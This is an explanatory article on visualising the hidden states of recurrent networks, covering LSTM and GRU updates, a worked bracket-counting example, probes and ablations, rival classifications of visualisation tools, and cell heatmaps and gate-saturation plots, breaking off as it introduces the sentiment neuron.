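# Visualising the hidden states of recurrent networks: activity progression, semantic progression and feature semantics

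## Recurrent networks and their hidden states

A recurrent neural network is a machine-learning model for sequences such as text, speech or music. It takes in one item at a time, such as a character or a word, and after each item it updates a vector of numbers called the hidden state, which serves as its memory of everything before. In the 2010s these networks did much of the world's machine translation and speech recognition, and researchers who wanted to know how they worked began to draw the hidden state as a coloured grid, as lines above the words of a sentence, or as points on a map. Some of these pictures show how the numbers change, some show how the meaning of the whole state changes, and others show what a single number in it means.

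Hidden states need to be visualised because nobody specifies what each number in them should represent. A programmer chooses the length of the hidden state vector and the form of the update rule, and training determines the rest.

### The update rule

The reading of one item is a time step. Write x_t for the vector that represents the item at time step t, and h_t for the hidden state after it. The simplest recurrent network, which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990, computes

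```
h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)
```

W and U are matrices of weights, b is a vector of constants, and f is a function, usually tanh, that acts on each coordinate separately. Tanh maps any number into the range between −1 and 1. The state normally starts at zero. W, U and b stay the same at every time step, so within one sequence only the input and the state change.

Each coordinate of the hidden state is called a unit, and its value at a given time step is its activation. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016), which describes a tool for browsing recurrent networks, instead calls a single unit a "hidden state", so its plots of hidden states are plots of units. To make a prediction, a further layer takes weighted sums of the activations. In a language model, these sums are converted into probabilities for the next word or character, and training adjusts all the weights to raise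 the probabilities of those that actually follow.

Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences. Training sends an error signal backwards through the time steps, and each step multiplies the signal by the weights in W and the slope of f. Over many steps it tends to shrink to nothing or to blow up. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to deal with this. An LSTM carries a second vector, the cell state c_t, beside the hidden state, and it controls both with gates, which are vectors of values between 0 and 1:

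```
f_t = σ(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f)       forget gate
i_t = σ(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i)       input gate
o_t = σ(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o)       output gate
g_t = tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t + b_g)    candidate values
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t-1} + i_t ⊙ g_t            cell state
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)                      hidden state
```

The function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. (The forget gate f_t has nothing to do with the function f above; the clash of letters is traditional.)

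Suppose one coordinate of the cell state, called a cell, holds the value 2. If the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, the cell still holds 2 after the next step, whatever the candidate value is. If both gates are 1 and the candidate is −1, it drops to 1. If both gates are 0, it returns to 0. The output gate then sets how much of the cell appears in the hidden state, so a cell can hold a value for a hundred steps while the matching unit of the hidden state stays at 0. Anyone who plots an LSTM therefore has to choose which vector to plot. Strobelt and colleagues built their tool to accept either, and found the cell state easier to work with.

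The addition in the fifth line helps with training. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) explains that a sum passes the error signal along unchanged, so the signal can travel back through many time steps until it reaches a forget gate near zero.

Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues proposed the gated recurrent unit (GRU) in 2014. It has two gates and no separate cell state. The reset gate controls how much of the old hidden state enters a vector of candidate values. The update gate then blends the old state with the candidates in proportions that add up to one.

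### Why the numbers are hard to read

The obvious difficulty in visualising hidden states is their size. The one-layer LSTMs that Karpathy and colleagues trained had between 64 and 512 cells, and *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) examined a GRU with two layers of 600 units. That GRU produces 1.2 million activations when it processes a thousand-word text.

Hidden states are hard to interpret less because of their size than because their activations have no simple cause. The hidden state h_t depends on h_{t-1}, which depends on h_{t-2}, and so on back to the start. Each activation at the tenth word therefore depends on all ten words, and its value does not show which of them mattered.

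In a distributed representation, a property of the input corresponds to a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for several properties. Training gives little reason to expect a separate unit for each property, because the layers that use the hidden state work with weighted sums of units, and a weighted sum can pick up a property from forty units as easily as from one. However, tanh and the gates act on one coordinate at a time, which makes single coordinates somewhat special and gives some reason to expect less spreading. How far a given network spreads its information has to be determined by examining it.

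### A network with two units

All of this happens even in a two-unit network, which is small enough to work through by hand. In this example, f leaves its input unchanged, b is zero, and both rows of W are (0.5, 0.5). The state starts at (0, 0). An opening bracket adds (1, 1), a closing bracket adds (−1, −1), and a letter adds (1, −1).

The input is "( a ( b ) )". Multiplying by W replaces both units with their average, after which the network adds the vector for the new character. At the first bracket the average is 0, and adding (1, 1) gives (1, 1). At "a" the average is 1, so the network adds (1, −1) to (1, 1) and gets (2, 0). At the second opening bracket the average of 2 and 0 is again 1, and the state becomes (2, 2). The rest goes the same way:

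| Character | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Half the sum | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ( | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| b | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half the sum of the two units is the bracket depth, the number of brackets still open. Half the difference (unit 1 minus unit 2) is 1 when the latest character is a letter and 0 when it is a bracket. Neither unit alone is enough to determine the depth or the character type. Unit 1 equals 2 both at "a", where the depth is 1, and at the second opening bracket, where the depth is 2. Unit 2 equals 1 both at a bracket where the depth is 1 and at a letter where the depth is 2.

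This works because W averages the two units, which keeps their mean and erases their difference. An opening bracket raises the mean by 1, a closing bracket lowers it by 1, and a letter leaves it unchanged because it adds 1 to one unit and subtracts 1 from the other. The same two units therefore store both a running count over the whole sequence, in their mean, and the effect of only the last character, in their difference.

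Another network could keep the depth in its first unit and the letter mark in its second. Its states would be (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0), (2, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), and with adjusted output weights it would make exactly the same predictions. A plot of a single unit would show the bracket depth in this network but not in the earlier one.

For brackets, which of the two emerges from training seems to depend on the architecture. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) trained networks with three hidden units on 10,000 balanced bracket strings of up to 50 characters to predict at every step which characters could legally come next. They then tested the networks on strings of 52 to 100 characters and counted a string as correct only if every prediction in it was right. Over ten runs, the median accuracy was 100 per cent for the LSTM, 84.4 per cent for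 the GRU and 7.2 per cent for the simple network. In practice, an LSTM with a single hidden unit was enough, and that network has only one cell in which to store the depth.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) explain in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* why an LSTM can count further than a GRU. With the forget and input gates at 1, an LSTM cell can go up or down by one as often as necessary. Every GRU unit stays between −1 and 1 because of tanh and the blending of old and new values, so a GRU can count only a little way. They trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten dimensions to recognise strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's, and plotted the activations. The LSTM used specific cells to count. The GRU's activations were much harder to interpret, and it made errors even on lengths that had occurred in training.

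The LSTM's counter was slightly inexact because its gates never quite reached 0 or 1, so a step up and a step down did not fully cancel. After training on strings with up to 100 a's, it counted reliably up to 256 and then drifted. The two-unit network's exact integers are therefore an idealisation, even for counting. Counting is also an especially easy case, since a single number that goes up and down is the natural way to store a count. It would be rash to expect grammar or topic to be stored as simply.

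### Three ways to draw the same states

A heatmap is a grid of coloured squares with a row for each unit and a column for each time step. For the two-unit network it has two rows and six columns. If darker means larger, the top row is light, medium, medium, dark (at "b"), light, blank, and the bottom row is light, blank, medium, light, light, blank. The two medium squares side by side in the top row, at "a" and at the second bracket, are evidence that unit 1 is not a depth counter, though someone who looks only at that row could easily mistake it for one because the darkest square falls inside the inner brackets. Strobelt and colleagues point out that the order of the rows in heatmaps of hidden states is generally meaningless, since swapping rows changes the picture but not the network.

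A line graph plots time steps on the horizontal axis and activation on the vertical axis, with one line per unit. Unit 1's line runs 1, 2, 2, 3, 1, 0 and unit 2's runs 1, 0, 2, 1, 1, 0. The lines meet at every bracket and are two apart at every letter, and the depth is the height halfway between them. With only two lines, this pattern is easier to see than in the heatmap, because people judge heights better than shades. A graph of 600 units is too tangled to read, so somebody has to choose which units to draw.

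A two-dimensional plot drops the time axis and shows each state as a point, here with unit 1 on the horizontal axis and unit 2 on the vertical. The states after brackets lie on the diagonal at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), while the states after the two letters lie off it at (2, 0) and (3, 1). Distance along the diagonal gives the depth and distance from it gives the letter mark, so both properties are visible although neither has its own axis. The points alone do not show the order of the states. The first and fifth states both fall on (1, 1), and only a trajectory, a line joining the points in sequence, shows that the network was there twice. Because these two states are identical, the network responds in the same way to the same subsequent input whether it has processed one bracket or five characters.

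A two-dimensional plot can show a hidden state with two units without loss. Plotting a state with hundreds of units requires a projection, which reduces each vector to two coordinates, and what the plot shows then depends heavily on what the projection discards.

### Probes and interventions

Visualisations can suggest what information a hidden state holds. One common way to check is to train a probe, a small separate model that predicts some property, such as bracket depth, from the hidden state. If the probe does well on states it was not trained on, the hidden states contain information about the property, whether or not the network uses it.

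An intervention changes or removes part of a running network's state so that the researcher can observe what happens to the output. Removal is called ablation. If the output changes, the altered part had some effect on it, which a probe cannot establish.

In the small network, a probe can read information from the state that has no influence on later states. After "b" the state is (3, 1), and a probe that computes half the difference detects the letter perfectly. Subtracting (1, −1) erases the letter mark and leaves (2, 2), but the next closing bracket still takes the network to (1, 1), and all later states are also unchanged. A layer that predicts the next character could still have used the mark at that one step. Subtracting (1, 1) from (3, 1) instead lowers the depth by one, and this does affect later states. The last two characters then take the network to (0, 0) and (−1, −1), a depth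 of minus one, as if the string had one closing bracket too many.

Ablating a single unit is cruder. Setting unit 1 to zero after "b" gives the state (0, 1), which corrupts both the depth and the letter mark, and the final state is then (−1.5, −1.5). An experimenter who saw only these errors would have trouble working out what unit 1 does.

*Under the Hood* (2018) used both methods to study how an LSTM language model handles agreement between English verbs and their subjects, which may be many words apart. It used probes to trace how the network's states carried information about number, then altered those states, which strongly improved the model's predictions of the verb's number. This improvement is more persuasive than worse predictions would have been, because almost any careless change to a state makes a network worse.

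### Recurrent networks since 2017

The transformer, which appeared in 2017, displaced recurrent networks in most work on language within a few years. It stores a representation of every earlier word and draws on them all through attention, a weighted look-up, instead of updating a state from word to word. This makes exact recall easier and lets training process all positions of a text in parallel, but memory use grows with the length of the text and computation grows with its square. In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) still describe transformers as the industry standard, and give this growth in memory and computation as the reason for the renewed interest in models with a memory of fixed size.

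Mamba is the best-known family of such models. It belongs to the state-space models, whose form comes from control theory, and the update in its second version is

```
h_t = α_t h_{t-1} + γ_t B_t x_t
```

where α_t is a number between 0 and 1. Anyone who has followed the LSTM will recognise the arrangement: α_t does the work of a forget gate and γ_t that of an input gate. There are two differences that matter for reading the state. The model computes α_t, γ_t and B_t from the current input alone, without consulting the old state, and no tanh stands between one state and the next. The update is therefore linear in the old state, like that of the bracket counter, except that the factor on the old state changes with each input.

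*Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) classes both Mamba and the mLSTM, a recent descendant of the LSTM, as linear recurrent networks. The mLSTM is the building block of the xLSTM language models. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared these models with transformers across 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. For the same amount of training computation, the xLSTM models predicted text better throughout. However, the comparison included only ordinary dense transformers, and average prediction error is a poor measure of exact recall from a long text, where recurrent models are weakest.

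Partly for that reason, large models now tend to mix the two designs. In July 2026, Kimi (2026) announced Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its model card lists 93 layers, 69 of which use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of which use transformer-style attention. Despite its name, Kimi Delta Attention is a recurrent layer, and Siems and colleagues analyse it as one. Its state is a matrix, whereas the LSTM's is a vector, so there is much more to visualise.

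Researchers have begun to study these newer states with older probes and interventions. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model, a dictionary of eight word pairs and a question about one of them. They took the output of one block of recurrent layers at the last position of the prompt and transplanted it into a prompt that asked about a different word. In 99 of 100 cases, the model answered the first prompt's question. Ablating the same block left accuracy at 100 per cent because later attention layers made up for the loss. An experimenter who used only ablation might therefore have concluded that the block was unimportant.

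*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) looked for concepts in the recurrent states of three generations of Mamba. It found that the states retained earlier content in a form that researchers could translate into words. Whether editing this content changed the model's behaviour depended on the task, how the researchers constructed the edit, and where in the model they made it.

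## Three categories of visualisation and the rival classifications

Visualisations of hidden states fall roughly into three groups. Activity progression shows how the numbers in the state change, semantic progression shows how the meaning of the whole state changes, and feature semantics shows what one part of the state means.

Activity progression is the way the values of units, gates or attention weights change from one time step to the next. This category includes heatmaps with a row for each unit and line graphs such as those central to LSTMVis, the browsing tool that Strobelt and colleagues built. It also includes heatmaps of attention weights, which in a translation network show how heavily each input word counts towards each output word. These visualisations show researchers when something happened inside the network and how large it was, but not what it meant.

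Semantic progression is how the meaning of the whole hidden state changes over the time steps. Visualising it requires the extra step of translating each state into something a person can understand, usually the output the network would give if the sequence stopped there. For a network that classifies film reviews, Garcia, Munz and Weiskopf (2021), in *Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states*, coloured each word by the classification the network would give if the review ended at that word.

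Feature semantics is what a single unit, a group of units or a direction in the state space stands for. Visualisations of it mostly leave out time, since a claim about what a unit stands for has to hold over many sequences. Karpathy and colleagues, for example, found single LSTM cells that respond to an open bracket or the start of a web address. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* introduced RNNVis, a tool that links groups of units to word clouds.

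The three categories are a working division, not established terminology. People who build or survey these tools divide the subject in several other ways, some of which cover things this division misses.

### The bracket counter under each category

For example, the activity progression of the two-unit bracket counter on the input "( a ( b ) )" is the line graph of its two units. One can also reduce the activity to a single number per step, the straight-line distance between consecutive states. Starting from (0, 0), the distances are about 1.4, 1.4, 2, 1.4, 2 and 1.4. The two larger jumps fall on the brackets that follow a letter, because these brackets both change the depth and erase the letter mark. The other four steps are the same size, although the network reads a bracket at two of them and a letter at the other two.

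The semantic progression, or sequence of answers, depends on the network's task. If the task is to report the bracket depth, the answers are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0. If the task is to decide whether every bracket has been closed, the answers are "no" five times and then "yes". In the second case the answer doesn't change until the last character, even though the activations change at every step.

Under feature semantics, unit 1 represents the depth plus the letter mark, and unit 2 represents the depth minus the letter mark. Neither combination is a natural feature, whereas the two diagonal directions are cleaner because one represents the depth and the other the letter mark.

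Knowing one of these three things is not always enough to work out the other two. The alternative network, which keeps the depth in one unit and the letter mark in the other, has the same semantic progression, but its lines and the meanings of its units are different. A researcher who knew only the semantic progression, even perfectly, could not tell which of the two networks they had. The distances between successive states would not help much either, since they all shrink by the same factor in the alternative network.

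### Translating a vector into a prediction

Visualising semantic progression requires a method of turning vectors into meanings, and that method can go wrong. Garcia and colleagues used the network's own output layer, which is safe because the prediction they show after the tenth word is exactly what the network would predict for a review made up of those ten words. However, an output layer accepts only the final hidden state, so it cannot be applied directly to a gate or to the cell state.

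Sawatzky, Bergner and Popowich (2019), in *Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings*, wanted to compare all the vectors inside an LSTM. They trained a language model with two layers of 300 units on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, with a vocabulary of 14,787 words. They then fitted a separate linear classifier to each of 17 kinds of vector in the network to predict the next word from that vector alone. Their tool draws each prediction as a small bar chart of the likeliest words beside a coloured rectangle. The colour shows the most probable part of speech and fades towards white as the probability spreads over other parts of speech.

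The main example is the sentence "'we stand in solidarity,' she emphasized." After "she", the network predicts a verb. In the second layer, the part of the old cell state that survives the forget gate still weakly predicts a noun. The new material from the input gate predicts a verb, as does the sum of the two. One step earlier, at the closing quotation mark, the old material determines the sum's prediction, which the output gate then appears to override. So a state's meaning can change within a single time step, between one line of the LSTM's equations and the next. A definition of semantic progression that mentions only time steps omits these changes.

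How far the example can be trusted depends on the classifiers, which Sawatzky and colleagues measured by perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. The LSTM scored 66.5, and the classifier for the second layer's final hidden state scored 70, which is close enough to show that the method works there. For the second layer's cell state, and for the part of it that the forget gate retains, perplexity was several orders of magnitude higher than for any other vector.

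Sawatzky and colleagues attribute this to the role of the cell state, which carries information for later steps and yields a prediction only in combination with the rest of the network. That is probably part of the explanation, but a classifier that gave every word the same probability would score 14,787, and a gap of several orders of magnitude implies a worse score than that. Missing information alone cannot make a classifier worse than uniform guessing, but a bad fit can, perhaps because values in the cell state can grow large. The story about "she" relies on these two kinds of vector, so it is best taken as an illustration of what such a tool could show.

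### Single units or whole states

Smith, Smith and colleagues, in *Visualising State Space Representations of LSTM Networks*, classify explanations differently. They distinguish explanations of single nodes (their word for units) from global explanations, which concern the network's state as a whole, and they see most earlier work on recurrent networks as concerned with nodes. They object that plotting a line for each node becomes hard to read as networks grow. With two layers of four nodes, they could still spot a pattern in the eight lines if they knew what to look for. With 32 nodes in each layer, there are 64 lines and the pattern is much harder to find, and some networks have thousands of nodes.

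Other researchers had already projected the activations of image-recognition networks into two dimensions, but they had not tracked activations through a sequence. Smith and colleagues did so by mapping an LSTM's whole state over time.

Such a map does not fit neatly under either kind of progression. Smith and colleagues admit that they still do not know what the states contain. They can only see whether the network has returned to a state like an earlier one. An uncoloured trajectory therefore shows the activity progression of the whole state. It begins to show semantic progression when the colour of each point represents something meaningful, such as the value the network predicts next.

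Researchers disagree about which level is worth looking at. Strobelt and colleagues experimented with projections and summary statistics, found that these revealed little on large datasets, and stayed with single units. Sawatzky and colleagues doubt that raw activations reveal much about the flow of information. RNNVis is based on the view that plotting activations directly cannot explain single units, because most of the interpretable information is spread across many of them.

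The choice of networks may explain some of this. Smith and colleagues worked with artificial waves and with the water use of student accommodation, where the state mainly has to encode a position in a cycle, which appears as a loop on a two-dimensional map. Strobelt and colleagues worked mostly with language models and with datasets that typically exceed a million time steps. A language model's state has to encode far more, and two dimensions may be too few to show it.

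### From input to output

Garcia and colleagues organise the subject by the path that information takes through the network. They list three challenges, without claiming that the list is exhaustive:

- how each input affects the hidden state, given that the same word can have very different effects depending on the words before it;
- how the states spread out in their high-dimensional space, and whether states that belong to different classes mix there;
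- how the intermediate states relate to the prediction, and how the prediction changes as more of the sequence arrives.

The last of these is close to semantic progression, and the effect of each input is a large part of what people look for in activity progression. The layout of the state space has no equivalent among the three categories, since it is neither a change over time nor the meaning of one feature. Feature semantics is missing from the list of challenges. Garcia and colleagues treat every state as a single point and do not examine its individual features.

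Such headings are hard to keep separate, even in Garcia and colleagues' own tool. They assign the view that traces one review's path across a map of states to two of the challenges, the effect of the input and the link to the prediction. More surprisingly, they assign the coloured review and a heatmap of the predictions for each class to the effect of the input on the hidden state, although both views display predictions. A word can change the state a great deal without changing the prediction, as every character except the last does in the bracket counter that judges completeness. Their bar chart of the distances between successive states measures the effect of an input on the state more directly.

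*Predicting Process Behaviour using Deep Learning* (2016), a study of business processes, uses a different set of three categories: visualisations of the embedding matrix, of state activation and of state dynamics. The embedding matrix contains the vectors that represent the possible inputs, in this case events in a company's records. It comes before any recurrence, so none of the categories for hidden states covers it. It was also not very informative in this study, as two-dimensional maps of the embeddings showed no obvious clusters of events for any of the datasets.

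### Subjects, charts and users

Braşoveanu and Andonie (2022), in *Visualizing and Explaining Language Models*, give each work several labels instead of one. Their table of work on recurrent and graph networks lists each entry's topic, what its visualisations show and the types of chart it uses. Listing subject and chart type separately is useful because the same type of chart can show different things. Heatmaps, for example, show attention weights in one row and neuron activations in another.

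The topics are less helpful because six of the eleven entries come under "hidden states", and these range from static figures to complete interactive systems. For transformers, Braşoveanu and Andonie add a distinction between focused visualisations, which deal with one subject such as attention, and holistic ones, which try to cover the entire model. They remark that even the broad tools for recurrent networks rarely include the network's training text, which matters because bad text can cause errors that no picture of the states would explain.

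After meeting with a group that works on language processing and another that works on computational biology, Strobelt and colleagues classified people into three roles. Architects develop or modify types of network. Trainers, who might be bioinformaticians, for example, apply a known type to their own field of expertise. End users apply a finished network to new data, and mostly want to know what happened when something goes wrong. LSTMVis was first meant for architects, but feedback on an early version persuaded its designers to include trainers.

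This is connected to what a picture shows. Some people who used LSTMVis while training networks asked to see the most likely predictions at each word, and the designers added them as an optional row beneath the text. The row added some semantic progression to a tool built around activity.

The division into architects, trainers and end users was still in use in 2023, when La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues applied it in *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning*. They covered 67 interactive systems for all kinds of neural network, selected from an initial 196 papers. They assigned each system to the least expert group that could fully understand it, which placed 27 with architects, 30 with trainers and 10 with end users.

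They also sorted the systems into five categories by type of explanation. Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the prediction. Learned features are the concepts that neurons, groups of neurons or layers recognise. Explanations by example retrieve training samples that the network treats as similar to the current input. Counterfactuals are small changes to an input that would produce a different prediction. Model behaviour covers patterns in how the network reacts to a set of inputs.

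The "learned features" category in La Rosa and colleagues' survey is nearly the same as feature semantics, and they place RNNVis there. Neither activity progression nor semantic progression has its own category. This is understandable, since most of the surveyed systems deal with images and other data that a network does not read step by step, but it leaves tools for recurrent networks without an obvious category.

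La Rosa and colleagues discuss LSTMVis under explanations by example, counterfactuals and model behaviour. Explanation by example suits it well because the tool searches a large text for passages with similar hidden-state activity. The counterfactual category fits less well because the search does not look for passages that lead to a different prediction.

All ten systems for end users in the survey rely on feature attribution, and none offers learned features. This suggests that feature semantics, or what a unit stands for, has so far interested people who build networks more than people who use them. However, the survey excludes static pictures, so these counts omit many published figures of hidden states.

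### Overlaps and gaps

The three categories run together three separate choices. A picture can show values or meanings, it can cover part of the state or all of it, and it can keep the time steps apart or pool them. That makes eight combinations, of which the three names cover four:

| What the picture shows | Part of the state | Whole state |
|---|---|---|
| Values, step by step | A line for each unit: activity progression | Distances between successive states: activity progression |
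| Values, pooled over time | How often each gate is almost fully open or shut: no name | A map of states without labels: no name |
| Meanings, step by step | Predictions decoded from gates: no name | The answer after each word: semantic progression |
| Meanings, pooled over time | Word clouds for groups of units: feature semantics | A map of states coloured by class: no name |

The unnamed combinations are ordinary. Karpathy and colleagues plotted how often gates are almost fully open or shut, and maps coloured by class are common. One could stretch the existing names to cover them, which is harmless for most purposes as long as readers don't take "progression" to imply that a picture without a time axis is inferior.

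The categories distinguish single pictures fairly well but overlap when applied to tools, because a useful tool generally combines several pictures. LSTMVis falls under activity progression when a user looks at its lines, and under feature semantics when the user selects a few units and searches for other passages that activate them. The study of business processes used LSTMVis in both ways. It looked for cells that were active for some inputs but not for others, then checked its guesses against similar inputs. It concluded that certain cells represented single events and that another represented a particular sequence of three events. RNNVis also covers both categories, as it is designed to explain what each unit captures and to let users explore how the hidden states behave over a whole sequence.

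A picture's category depends on what its colours and axes measure, not on the type of chart. A heatmap of activations shows activity progression, while the heatmap of class predictions by Garcia and colleagues, which also has time steps as columns, shows semantic progression. Changing only the colours of a map of states can change its category. Smith and colleagues coloured the points for their artificial waves by position in the cycle, but coloured those for the water data by predicted value, because a given hour on a Monday need not resemble the same hour on a Friday.

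A more serious gap is that the categories do not cover how a network acquires its states during training, since "progression" here refers to time steps within a sequence. In the bracket counter, for instance, a picture of the finished network cannot show whether the depth or the letter mark appeared first during training. Few tools address this. La Rosa and colleagues found that almost all the systems for learned features start from a trained network, and that only a couple let users watch the features develop. A researcher can draw any of these pictures at several stages of training, so it seems better to treat training as a further axis than as a fourth category.

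The categories also do not cover causes. The letter mark in the bracket counter, for instance, has a clear meaning but no effect on later states. Strobelt and colleagues concede that LSTMVis cannot confirm or refute a hypothesis about what a network has learned, and present it as a source of clues for further analysis. La Rosa and colleagues want more systems that let users change the input or the inside of the model and watch the result. Their category of counterfactuals only partly meets this need, because changing the input can show that a word matters but not which part of the state carried its effect. To find that part, a researcher has to intervene on the state itself, which can be combined with any of these visualisations.

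## Heatmaps of cells and gates

A heatmap of a single cell can be drawn on the text itself, with each character coloured by the cell's value just after the network has read it. In 2015, Karpathy and colleagues used such heatmaps to look for cells with a recognisable function in character-level language models.

### Cells that track quotations, lines and code

*Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* uses two texts with very different amounts of structure: Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, which is 3,258,246 characters of almost entirely plain English, and the Linux kernel source code, which is 6,206,996 characters full of brackets, comments and indentation. The paper trains simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs of several sizes, with one, two or three layers, to predict the next character. The cells it visualises come from the best LSTM on each text.

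The colour of each character shows tanh(c), where c is the cell's value, on a scale from red at −1 to blue at +1. A cell's value has no fixed limit, so it must be squashed to fit the scale, but this makes large values hard to tell apart. The values 1, 2 and 3 become 0.76, 0.96 and 0.995, and a cell that counts from 2 upwards looks almost uniformly blue. The heatmap therefore suits cells that switch on and off better than cells that count. It also leaves out the output gate, so a deep blue character may mark a value that the gate blocks from the rest of the network.

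One cell in the *War and Peace* network has a value that is high at the start of each line and falls a little with every character until the next line begins. Other cells turn on inside quotation marks, inside comments and strings in code, or inside the brackets that follow an "if". Another cell's value rises as the code becomes more deeply indented.

The quotation cell is the most surprising of these because it stays on through a quotation of about 230 characters. During training, error signals travelled back through only 100 time steps, so no signal could directly link the end of such a quotation to its beginning. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell learned from shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones.

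They give no figure for the share of cells that a person can read in this way. Karpathy informally estimated it at about 5 per cent, which would be about 25 cells in an LSTM with 512, and he could not interpret a large portion of the rest. He judged the cells by eye and stated no criterion, so the estimate is reliable only roughly to an order of magnitude.

The networks' predictions are consistent with the heatmaps. Karpathy and colleagues compared their LSTM with a statistical model that predicts each character from only the last 20. Lines in the novel are about 70 characters long, and the LSTM was clearly better at predicting where they end. For closing braces in the code, they grouped the results by distance from the matching opening brace. The LSTM was only slightly better at distances of up to 20 characters. Its advantage grew until the distance reached about 60 characters, then slowly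 shrank. So the network as a whole keeps track of lines and braces over long stretches, but this comparison doesn't show which cells are responsible.

### Gate saturation plots

Coloured text shows a cell's value at each point in one passage. To find out how cells behave over a whole test set, Karpathy and colleagues calculated the fractions of time each gate spent left-saturated (almost shut, with a value below 0.1) and right-saturated (almost fully open, with a value above 0.9).

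Every gate then becomes a circle on a scatter plot. The horizontal axis gives the fraction of time the gate is right-saturated (above 0.9), and the vertical axis gives the fraction of time it is left-saturated (below 0.1). A forget gate that is right-saturated at 70 characters out of 100 and left-saturated at 20 lies at (0.7, 0.2). The two fractions cannot add up to more than one, so all the circles fall inside a triangle. Gates that are nearly always open are in the bottom right corner, gates that are nearly always shut are at the top left, and gates that mostly take middling values are near the origin.

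Several forget gates were in the bottom right corner. The cells they control keep almost everything from one character to the next, and Karpathy and colleagues describe these cells as nearly perfect integrators. No forget gate was in the top left corner, so no cell erased its contents at every step. The output gates showed that no cell was always visible to the rest of the network or always hidden from it.

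Many gates in the second and third layers also behaved almost like switches, while those in the first layer were mostly partly open. Karpathy and colleagues found this in all their models and admit that they struggled to explain it. In a three-layer GRU, the first layer's reset gates were almost never fully open and its update gates were rarely shut. The researchers take this to mean that the first layer barely uses its previous state and responds mainly to the current input.

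That reading may be a little too strong. An update gate that is rarely below 0.1 could still be at 0.5 most of the time. Half of the old state would then remain after each step, and about 3 per cent after five steps. That memory is short, but in a layer that reads characters it could span most of a word.

The threshold of 0.9 is also generous for a claim about long memory, because the losses multiply. If nothing new enters a cell, the share of its value that remains depends on the forget gate as follows:

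| Forget gate at every step | After 10 characters | After 100 characters | After 230 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 39% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 10% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 79% |

All three gates count as right-saturated and would appear at the same point on the plot, even though one lets its cell's contents fade within a sentence and another could preserve information about a quotation mark for 230 characters. A network can also refresh a fading cell by writing to it again through the input gate, which a plot of forget gates does not show.

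The circles also don't show when a gate shuts. If the line-length cell resets by shutting its forget gate at each new line, the gate is shut for roughly one character in 70. Its circle would then lie at a height of about 0.014, hardly distinguishable from that of a cell that never resets. A plot of the gate against time would show the difference at a glance.

### What a readable cell proves

A person can set a cell's weights by hand so that it remembers whether a quotation is open. Karpathy and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training on real text ever finds such weights, since it could easily get stuck on a worse solution. They found several clear examples, though one would be enough to show that it does.

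To show that a cell is the network's quotation detector, we would need evidence that it follows quotations in new passages and that the network's predictions depend on it. The heatmaps cover only a few passages, and the paper gives no error rate for any of the cells.

Cells can match a pattern in the text by chance more easily than it may seem. If a passage alternates between speech and narration in eight stretches, and each of 512 cells is on or off at random in each stretch, a given cell has a 1 in 128 chance of matching the pattern perfectly or being its exact reverse. About four cells would therefore appear to detect quotations perfectly. Real cells do not switch at random, and a cell that switches at the exact character where speech begins or ends is stronger evidence than this calculation allows. Checking a second passage with eight stretches would still help, because each of the four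 chance matches would have only a 1 in 256 chance of matching in the same way again.

In *Investigating the temporal dynamics of electroencephalogram (EEG) microstates using recurrent neural networks*, Sikka, Jamalabadi and colleagues (2020) reduced each brain recording to a sequence of four recurring patterns of electrical activity, A to D, and trained an LSTM to compress and reconstruct these sequences. They coloured the sequences by the value of one cell at a time, also from red to blue. Many cells were too complex to interpret, but one seemed to respond to pattern A, and another to transitions to and from C and D.

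Sikka and colleagues then averaged each of these two cells' activations for every pattern, and its change in activation for every transition. For one cell, only pattern A had a positive average, which agreed with the heatmap. The averages described the other cell more exactly than the heatmap had, showing that it distinguished A and B from C and D and tracked transitions between the two pairs. Such averages are harder to misread than colours, but they don't correct for selection, because the cells had already been picked out by eye.

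Even when a cell's activity matches a feature perfectly, its heatmap doesn't show what the other cells are doing. It can show that the cell follows quotations, but fifty others may follow them too, less clearly. Other cells turned out to follow the same feature as the best-known readable unit, though less clearly than it did.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a much larger model than Karpathy's. It was a variant of the LSTM with a single layer of 4,096 units. They trained it for about a month on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte, which in English is nearly always one character. The model received no labels showing which reviews were favourable.

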